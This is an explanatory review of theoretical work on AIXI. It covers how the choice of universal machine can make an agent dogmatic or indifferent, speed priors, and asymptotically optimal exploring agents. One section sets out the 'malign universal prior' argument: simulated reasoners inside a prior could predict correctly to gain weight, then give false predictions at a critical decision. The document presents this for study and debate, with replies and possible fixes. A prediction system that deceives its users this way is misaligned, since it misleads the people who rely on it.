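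Designers can protect a rare family of environments by giving it a larger share of the training data. Li and Teng prove that the bound for that family then depends on this share and no longer on the family's original rarity. But designers must know in advance which rare cases matter. Rare cases may also be a bigger problem for an agent than for a pure predictor, because the agent's own actions can lead it into histories that hardly occurred in training.

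Catt and colleagues propose combining Self-AIXI with language models or similar networks, which would predict both the environment and the agent. They add that Self-AIXI's guarantees no longer hold if a black-box network replaces the Bayesian mixture over policies.

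## How much depends on the prior, and would a different one repair AIXI?

AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but which programs are short depends on the universal Turing machine that runs them. Hutter's definition allows any universal machine. A bad choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, but it can determine how an agent behaves for the rest of its life.

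### Why a predictor recovers

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much the choice of machine can matter. A million coin tosses give a string of results, $s$. On an ordinary universal machine, almost certainly no short program prints $s$, so the probability of $s$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine could print $s$ when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, this machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It is also universal, but on it $s$ has a probability of more than ½.

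A predictor that uses the odd machine initially gives $s$ a high probability. If the real sequence is different, the hypothesis that it is $s$ loses all its weight at the first symbol that doesn't match. Every program for the ordinary machine also runs on the odd one with a single extra bit in front, so Solomonoff's bound of about 1.4 errors per bit of program rises by only 1.4. For any other pair of machines, the bound also rises by a constant.

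The predictor recovers because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only what follows from the action it takes, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to show that AIXI has no guarantee like the predictor's, by constructing universal priors under which AIXI behaves terribly.

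### The dogmatic prior

Pick any computable policy π, such as one that always does nothing, and any small number ε. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture ξ′ under which AIXI follows π for as long as the original mixture ξ gives π a value above ε. The proof goes like this:

1. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while every action is the one π would take. After the first other action, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments.
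2. Mix ν with the original mixture: $$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$ Every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight. No weight falls to zero, so ξ′ is a universal mixture as well.
3. Suppose the agent has followed π so far and its history is $h$. Up to this point ν and ξ gave the percepts exactly the same probability, so neither has gained on the other. The weight of ν is $$\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$ and it stays there for as long as the agent follows π.
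4. Compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, it can expect at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, because ν and ξ agree about what π earns, and by assumption this is more than ε. Any other action earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in the rest of the mixture, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% certain that it will be punished forever if it disobeys. Deviating is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if every other environment gave the full reward from then on. Following π is worth more than 0.01, so AIXI follows π. As long as it obeys, it can't find out that the threat is false, because environments with and without the threat look the same.

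The machine behind this prior is close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run any program of the original machine with $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. In prediction, 7 extra bits would add about ten errors to Solomonoff's bound, but here they can make an agent follow the policy built into the prior for its whole life.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If a policy π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half. The prior can likewise keep AIXI at a poor slot machine or in a pointless loop, as long as it earns some reward there.

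The proviso matters because AIXI leaves π once it expects π to earn almost nothing. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward therefore leaves π as soon as it is nearly sure that π's next guess is wrong, since following π is then worth close to 0. Following π is worth more to an agent that looks further ahead, because that agent also counts the later bits that π will get right.

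A smaller ε makes the agent follow π for longer. The original mixture gives π a positive value after every history, and there are only finitely many histories of up to, say, a thousand steps, so a small enough ε makes AIXI follow π for the first thousand steps in any environment. Under discounting, rewards far enough in the future hardly count, so the dogmatic AIXI can start its life with almost exactly the value of π. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. A separate drive to explore, which AIXI lacks, would eventually lead the agent to test the threat.

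### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other example involves no threats. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ steps. A modified machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. It flips the agent's action at each step $t$ where bit $t$ of the mask is 1, then runs the rest of the program as usual on the resulting actions.

All masks have the same weight. At each step, programs with half the total weight receive the opposite of the agent's action, and learning one bit of the mask gives no information about the next. The agent's actions therefore have no effect on the probabilities of its percepts under this mixture, so all policies have the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

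This machine is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. An agent that lives for 10,000 steps needs a mask of 10,000 bits, so the machine has no programs shorter than that, and a longer life would need a different machine. A predictor would suffer on it as well, since Solomonoff's bound allows errors in proportion to the length of the shortest program. (The Gödel prior is different again, because it disables AIXItl and leaves AIXI alone.)

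### An intelligence test that depends on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the value of a policy at the start of its life, averaged over all environments under the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, but no policy reaches either value, because some environments always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, as long as the test and AIXI use the same mixture.

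If AIXI and the measure that scores it use different mixtures, AIXI can get almost any score. Leike and Hutter prove that some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is the score of an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. To show this, they take a computable policy with a very low score and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy.

They also keep AIXI fixed and change the weights on the environments used to score it. One environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would take first, and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other. If this environment gets 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some universal mixture.

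The measure has another oddity, which does not depend on a strange machine. With a geometric discount of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. A table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of up to 459 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, even if its actions after that were useless. The table would be enormous but finite, so some computer program contains it.

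Hutter had also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal, meaning that its losses against any other policy, weighted by the prior, never exceed its gains. Leike shows in his thesis that a policy has this property exactly when it has the highest Legg-Hutter score, so the property is not a separate point in AIXI's favor.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Plain Pareto optimality uses no weights, so changing the machine cannot affect it. It fails as a standard because every policy satisfies it. Suppose somebody claims that policy B beats policy A, meaning it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ, so after some history A would go left, say, and B would go right.

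Leike and Hutter build an environment that first reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent goes left and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, so the claim is false. The same construction works for any two policies that differ, so every policy is Pareto optimal. It works even if A is uncomputable, because the program needs to contain only one history and one action. The environment has finitely many internal states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial in classes much smaller than AIXI's.

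Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of the choice of machine, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems show that requiring the machine to be universal does not rule out bad behaviour, though they do not show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary machine. The next question is what further requirement one could add.

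### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs look contrived, so the obvious repair is to require a natural one. Hutter called formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

An old puzzle shows why choosing a universal machine is hard. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2020 and blue afterwards". In a language whose basic words are grue and bleen, the second hypothesis is just "all emeralds are grue", and the first one needs the date. A universal machine is a language in this sense, and we cannot use simplicity alone to choose which language to start from.

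Müller tried to get around this by ranking machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, since an unnatural machine should be hard to imitate. The odd machine at the beginning of this section can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary one needs all million bits of $s$ to imitate the odd one.

To turn this into numbers, Müller starts with any universal machine and feeds it random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so it has in effect become that machine. This produces a random walk among universal machines, once steps to non-universal machines are left out. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, wherever it began, that frequency would be the machine's probability. Averaging over the machines with these probabilities would then give each string a probability that did not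 depend on any particular machine.

But the walk never settles. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. Machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits and turns into an ordinary machine if they are all 0. In every other case it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The probability of staying on the chain forever is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\cdots\approx0.289$$

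A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning, which rules out a stable distribution. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine spends most of its time imitating a slightly altered copy of itself.

Stable frequencies do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set starts to behave like one particular universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But somebody has to pick the string and the machine, so the choice is still arbitrary.

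Müller also found a more general obstacle. In any set of machines for which the method works, we can swap two outputs throughout, so that every machine that would have printed $s$ prints a million zeros, and vice versa. The new machines imitate each other exactly as easily as the old ones, so the method ranks them in the same way. But the probabilities of $s$ and a million zeros have been exchanged. Relations between machines therefore cannot show which of the two strings should count as the simple one.

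He argues, but does not prove, that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. A method could escape it by tying strings to particular things in the world, such as the readings of a given camera, but the prior would then depend on the choice of those things, as it now depends on the choice of machine.

### Short translations in both directions

A more modest proposal is to start from a reference machine that people already consider reasonable, and to accept another machine only if each can run the other's programs with few extra bits. This is meant to stop anyone from hiding a complicated prejudice in a machine.

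Leike and Hutter worked out how their two bad machines would do:

| Machine | Extra bits to run the reference machine on it | Extra bits to run it on the reference machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | 7, for ε = 0.01 | A description of π and of ε, plus a constant |
| Indifferent | The lifetime $m$ | A description of $m$, plus a constant |

The rule excludes the indifferent machine if the agent has a long life, and it excludes dogmatic machines for complicated policies. But "always do nothing" has a very short description, so a machine that makes AIXI do nothing could pass in both directions. A stricter limit would only partly help. For example, a limit of 3 bits in the first column still allows ε = ⅛, and AIXI would then keep to any simple policy that it expected to earn more than an eighth of the maximum.

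Leike and Hutter's own objection is that the rule just moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

### Speed priors

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. A 20-bit program that needs a billion steps to print its output gets the same weight as one that needs a hundred. In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. This also makes the prior computable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to prove how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute.

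They studied Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler one of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Both sums run over the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. The second formula holds up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber defined his prior through a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, each program of length $\ell\le i$ gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time.

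Solomonoff's prior gives a 20-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps about a million times as much weight as a 40-bit program that takes $2^{10}$ steps. $S_{Kt}$ gives both programs a weight of $2^{-50}$. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ again gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight, because it counts length twice.

Under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$. In the long run, only the fastest programs for the data matter, because the weight of much slower ones becomes negligible by comparison. Schmidhuber's prior has the same two properties.

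The loss of accuracy is moderate. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. After a million symbols, its running time has reduced its weight in $S_{Kt}$ by a factor of $10^{12}$, or about 40 bits, so the bound on the number of errors is roughly the one Solomonoff's predictor would have for a 140-bit program. The bound grows with the logarithm of $n$, while Solomonoff's stays constant.

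Filan and colleagues proved this for every sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, they bounded the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities:

$$\text{extra loss}\le 2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

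Here $L_n$ is the loss of the informed predictor over the first $n$ symbols. Since $L_n$ is at most $n$, the extra loss per symbol goes to zero. The same proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because that prior squares the factor for length. The bound on a sequence of coin flips then grows in proportion to $n$, so it gives no guarantee.

Computing the priors is expensive:

| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
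|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Useful bound for random sequences | Yes | None proved |
| Computing time, any string | At most doubly exponential | At most exponential |
| Computing time, polynomial-time sequence | At most exponential | Polynomial |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for every string. If one were, a program could run the predictor and always print the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence would take polynomial time to compute, so the predictor would have to make only logarithmically many errors on it, but by construction it makes one at every step. As Filan and colleagues point out, Solomonoff's prior and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk described a predictor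 that runs in polynomial time, but its designer has to fix a time limit in advance, and it may fail on any sequence that takes longer to compute.

Speed priors do much more to fix AIXI's incomputability than its dependence on the choice of machine. They still depend on program length, which varies with the machine chosen. A penalty for slowness also doesn't remove the dogmatic threat, since checking whether an agent has obeyed a simple policy takes very little time. Leike and Hutter note that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent can become dogmatic if its weights can be changed freely. Filan and colleagues' results also cover only prediction, and only in worlds that can be computed in polynomial time.

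### Fewer environments

Another option is to restrict the prior to a smaller class of environments. Hutter suggested studying AIXI in restricted classes first, to get stronger guarantees. A simple real environment isn't enough, as the slot machines and the prediction task showed. If the agent still considers all computable environments possible, it can still be deterred by the one that punishes disobedience.

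The agent's own hypotheses have to exclude that threat. Leike and Hutter mention one important class where this works, ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Hutter had proved that the Bayes-optimal policy for such a class is strongly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows without limit.

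A prior over these environments can still be badly wrong, but it cannot include a permanent punishment, because the agent can recover from anything it tries. With a growing horizon, the reward lost to a temporary setback eventually becomes small compared with the value of what the agent might learn. However, this argument relies on the simplifying assumptions of ordinary reinforcement learning theory that AIXI was supposed to do without.

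### Could simulated reasoners sway the prior?

The problems described so far come from machines that somebody chose badly or maliciously. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", that Solomonoff's prior has a problem on natural machines too. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is the standard account of the argument.

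Solomonoff's prior does not penalize programs for running a long time. A very short program can simulate an entire universe for an enormous time, and some of these universes may produce intelligent life. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent beings and an instruction for reading off one cell as output would together take about 16 bytes. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

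The beings in such a universe might work out that its laws are simple and that its output therefore counts as a hypothesis in the priors of others. If their goals extend beyond their own universe, they have a reason to control that output. In Xu's example, one program in the prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control what that program predicts by moving iron. They would have little reason to, because the program is complicated and so has almost no weight, but they could look for simpler output channels.

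Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict a camera's data and will base an important decision on the predictions. The simulated beings could predict the data correctly for a long time, so that their program gains weight, and then give a false prediction when the decision comes.

Xu argues that such a program needs no extra bits to encode the lie. It contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the beings who evolve there form the plan to lie. Xu offers this as a reply to the objection that the program must lose to an honest one because "predict correctly, then lie at step $N$" takes more bits to describe than "predict correctly".

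The simulated beings' program matters only if it is short enough to compete with an honest one, which has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it. The beings can save bits on the second step, because they care only about places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision and where the chosen machine makes the beings' own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the beings could concentrate their predictions by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which would save 30 to 40 bits. That saving would be decisive if the two programs were otherwise about equally long, but nobody has calculated the length of either.

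Solomonoff's error bound still holds, but it gives little reassurance. Xu estimates that the data leading up to such a decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. If the shortest honest program is that long (8 million bits), the bound allows about 11 million errors, and a single one at the right moment might be enough.

### Replies to the argument

One difficulty is that the simulated beings cannot see which part of their universe is the output. A universal machine only writes to its output tape and never reads from it, so nothing in the simulated world depends on the tape's contents. The beings would have to guess, and a universe's simplest output channels may lie in places or times that they cannot reach. Christiano's answer, as Xu reports it, is that the honest program has the same problem, because someone's typing at a particular time is not a simple output channel of our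 universe either. The comparison therefore depends on which program needs less code to specify its channel. Xu adds that the beings could use many channels at once.

Many civilisations might try to sway the same decision in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe may have most of the influence, since weight falls exponentially with program length. If a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with probability 1%, so that they rarely interfered with each other.

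The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more technical doubt in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no being inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear what it would mean for such beings to search for universes where somebody uses it. A reply to the post argues that one may assume, as an idealisation, that competent beings would find a good approximation. This preserves the argument but makes it less precise, because the weight their program would gain depends on how well they could approximate the prior.

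Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. He reasoned that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives high probability to our being in a simulation whose creators will interfere, then perhaps we should believe that too, in which case there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he now partly accepts the argument because the universal prior does not give high probability to a computer running it, so the probabilities it assigns to claims about its own situation can differ from those of the people who use it.

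Changing the prior could help. A speed prior would penalise a program for the time a civilisation needs to evolve, work out its physics and simulate other universes. Xu thinks this might put such programs far behind their competitors, though a universe with very fast inhabitants could still win. He also reports the researcher Evan Hubinger's objection that a fast program can save time by searching for a good predictor, and that the search may settle on one with goals of its own. Another idea is to use very detailed historical data to choose the universal machine. A simulated civilisation would then have to reproduce that history to know whether its own universe counts as simple. This is the opposite of looking for a natural machine, because it protects the user by making the choice hard to predict.

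Others doubt that the prior causes the problem. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument relies little on Solomonoff's theory and that a more general one can replace it. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, traced the problem to the way an agent like AIXI frames its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has to predict the agent's own observations directly, so it must describe a world and also specify where in that world the observations come from. A hypothesis in which simulators care about this particular agent can specify that location more briefly.

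Kosoy thinks the danger applies to any agent that frames its hypotheses this way, prefers simple explanations and can reason well enough about which universes would contain simulators. Neither using a speed prior nor replacing the Bayesian mixture with a neural network would remove it. She presents this as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis to future work.

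## Which agents provably learn to act well in every environment?

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever, because AIXI explores only when its own beliefs make exploring look worthwhile. Suppose an agent goes left or right at every step, and left gives a reward of 0.5 as long as the agent has never gone right. In environment A, going right once makes every later reward 0. In environment B, right always gives a reward of 1 and left always gives 0.5. The agent starts out 99% sure of A, but B is true. It expects an average reward of at most 0.01 per step if it goes right, compared with 0.5 if it keeps going left, and going left teaches it nothing about which environment it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore goes left forever, however patient it is.

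The obvious fix is to make the agent explore even when its beliefs imply that exploring is suboptimal. The goal is asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, meaning that the gap between the agent's performance and the optimum shrinks to zero over time. Two negative results restrict which agents can achieve this.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof applies to every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, not only to contrived ones. In Leike's version, going left gives a reward of 0.5, while going right leads through a corridor with no reward and back to the start. The corridor gets longer over time, so that entering it at step $t$ uses up all but $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight.

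Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. At those moments its true value would be at most $1/t$, which goes to 0, and the value it expects would then go to 0 too. As in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable, this is impossible, because going left forever is worth 0.5 in this environment. The environment always keeps at least its prior weight $w$, so AIXI can always expect at least $w/2$. There must therefore be a last time AIXI enters the corridor.

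In another environment, identical up to that point, right pays 1 from then on. AIXI never discovers this and collects 0.5 forever instead of 1, so it fails even the weak form of asymptotic optimality. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". A longer horizon does not help, because the corridor grows with it.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, can achieve the strong form if the discount function is computable. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the agent is in a world where left always gives a reward of 0.5 and right always gives 0. The next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so going right 29 times in a row would cut the agent's value from 0.5 to less than 0.375. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so it must stop after some step $T$.

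Then there is another world that is the same up to step $T$, but where 29 consecutive moves to the right after that step unlock a reward of 1 for every further move to the right. The best policy is worth about 0.75 here, but the agent keeps getting 0.5 because it never makes those 29 moves. This world is computable even if the agent is not, because the world's program only has to contain the number $T$.

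This argument doesn't apply to random exploration. An agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ explores less and less often, but there is no fixed $T$ after which it stops, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

Exploring at random steps is still not enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an environment may reveal some of its behaviour only at rare moments. If those moments are steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ will explore at only one of them, on average, in its lifetime. If the probability declines more slowly, the same problem arises with rarer events. Exploration also has to last, as the lock that needs 29 moves in a row shows. Leike similarly argues that an asymptotically optimal agent must infinitely often explore for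 an entire effective horizon.

Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that manages this by exploring at random. It normally acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits the history so far. At each step $t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random moves with probability $1/t$. On average the bursts take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps, but they keep getting longer, so every finite sequence of moves eventually appears in one. In the two-armed example, the agent finds the better arm as soon as a burst includes a move to the right. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting.

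### Optimism

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter studied agents that explore because they are optimistic. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment it has not yet ruled out were the true one. In the example, the agent could get 1 in B but at most 0.5 in A, so it goes right at the first step, even though it is 99% sure that A is the true environment. If the environment it assumes has more reward than the true one, the agent discovers this by trying to get that reward.

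Cohen and colleagues note that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments. The class of all computable environments is difficult for an optimistic agent because it always contains another environment that gives full reward for some sequence of moves the agent has not tried. An agent that simply pursued the highest possible reward would never stop trying new sequences.

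### Exploring for the sake of knowledge

Orseau took a different approach with knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward altogether and maximise what they expect to learn. If the history grows from $h$ to $h'$, the information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

The gain is zero if the weights stay the same, and large if an environment that seemed unlikely turns out to be true. In the example, going left has an expected gain of zero, while going right reveals whether A or B is true. With natural logarithms, the gain from going right is 4.6 if B is true and 0.01 if A is true, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 4.6 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.056. The agent therefore goes right at some point before its horizon ends.

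An earlier design from 2011 sought percepts to which the mixture assigned low probability. This is equivalent to seeking information gain in deterministic environments, but pure noise is always improbable, so the agent can get stuck watching it. Seeking information gain avoids this problem because noise whose distribution the agent has already learned does not change the mixture's weights.

AIXI learns only the value of its own policy, whereas an information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of every course of action, including those it does not take. But the information-seeking agent does not use this knowledge to earn reward. In the example, it has nothing left to learn after one move to the right, so it is indifferent between rewards of 0.5 and 1.

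Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) combines this agent with AIXI. At each step it calculates how much it could expect to learn over its effective horizon. If this amount exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls towards 0 over time, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes the action AIXI would take.

Suppose the threshold is $1/\sqrt t$ and the discount is 0.99. The threshold falls below 0.056 at step 319, and BayesExp starts an exploration phase of 287 steps. It goes right at some point during this phase, because no other action would give it information. When the phase ends, it knows that B is true and goes right for the reward.

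BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration phases become rare. Outside these phases, the agent's predictions about every possible action are nearly right. But the agent can lose most of a horizon's reward in each phase, and BayesExp is deterministic, so it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal.

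### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a method for choosing between treatments of unknown quality: pick a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to your current belief in it, and act as if it were true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, applied it to general environments. Their agent repeats two steps:

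1. Draw an environment ρ at random according to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for ρ for one effective horizon.

In the example, each draw has a 1% chance of producing B. With a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of one per cent, the agent commits to each draw for 459 steps. It needs 100 draws on average to get B, so it goes left for about 45,000 steps before it tries the better arm. (The real agent's tolerance shrinks over time, which lengthens the horizon and the wait.)

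Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, however the horizon grows. The intuition is that the agent tends to correct its bad draws. If it draws an environment that predicts higher rewards than it then receives, that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts rewards that are too low is harder to rule out, because its predictions may be correct for the actions the agent takes while following it. However, the true environment keeps its weight, so the agent still draws it now and then. The agent then receives higher rewards than the wrong environment predicted, and the wrong environment loses weight. This argument is enough for deterministic environments. In random ones, a run of bad luck can look like proof that an environment is wrong, so Leike and colleagues used a different,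 statistical proof.

They also showed why the agent fails the strong form. Suppose moving left gives a reward of 0.5, and moving right twice in a row may start to give a larger reward at some unknown future step, but in fact never does. The agent cannot rule out that the larger reward has become available since it last tried, so it occasionally draws an environment in which it has. After the first unrewarded move to the right, going back would be best, but the agent has committed to the second. Its shortfall at that moment is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, which is 0.125 for γ = 0.5. With probability one this happens infinitely often, although it becomes less and less likely at any given step.

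Later papers, including both by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Convergence in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, and Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling has this property.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward in expectation under the agent's own prior. In another of their examples, one arm always gives a reward slightly below 1. Among many other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. Suppose the safe arm gives 0.995 and there are 1,000 others. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm and loses 5 in total compared with always choosing the best arm. Thompson sampling, trying one arm per step, loses about 500. If the class of environments contains the mixture ξ itself, a designer can reduce this loss by giving ξ a prior weight close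 to 1. The agent then draws ξ nearly every time it samples an environment, and acts as AIXI would when it does.

### Regret, and worlds that forgive mistakes

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current history, however bad that history is. Regret compares it with the best policy from the beginning:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\right]$$

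This is the undiscounted reward the agent has given up by step $m$. An agent learns in this sense if its regret is sublinear, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

No agent can learn to act well in every environment. Suppose the first move decides all future rewards. In one world, moving left gives a reward of 0 forever and moving right gives a reward of 1 forever. In another world, the rewards are swapped. Whichever move a policy makes first, its regret over $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two worlds.

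Leike and colleagues therefore assumed that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\right|\to 0$$

The first term is the best achievable value at step $t$ for an agent that has followed the optimal policy so far. The second is the best achievable value for an agent that has followed some other policy π, however bad, until then. In a recoverable environment the difference shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so an agent that switches to the optimal policy late loses almost nothing from that point on.

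B is recoverable because moving right gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent did before. In A, a single move right eliminates all later reward, so A is not recoverable. If A were the true environment, Thompson sampling would eventually draw B, move right and never receive reward again, but it would still count as asymptotically optimal.

Leike and colleagues proved that in a recoverable environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. If recovering from a mistake takes ten steps without reward, an agent with a constant discount of 0.99 always loses almost 10% of the remaining value, so the environment never becomes recoverable. If the horizon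 grows, ten steps become a shrinking part of it. The weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ give a horizon that grows without limit but slowly enough for the theorem.

Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that picks the worse of two arms at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows only logarithmically with time, but its shortfall does not converge to zero.

### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Like BayesExp, Inq explores to gain information, but it never commits to a long exploration.

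An expedition of length $m$ is a plan for the next $m$ steps that maximises the expected information gain. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including those that could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that the expedition was expected to yield when it started, and η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. With whatever probability is left, Inq takes the action that maximises expected reward.

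With η = 1, Inq in the example has a 0.056 probability of taking the one-step expedition to the right at each step until it does so. It therefore tries the better arm within 18 steps on average. After that it has nothing left to learn, so its probability of exploring drops to 0 and it goes right forever.

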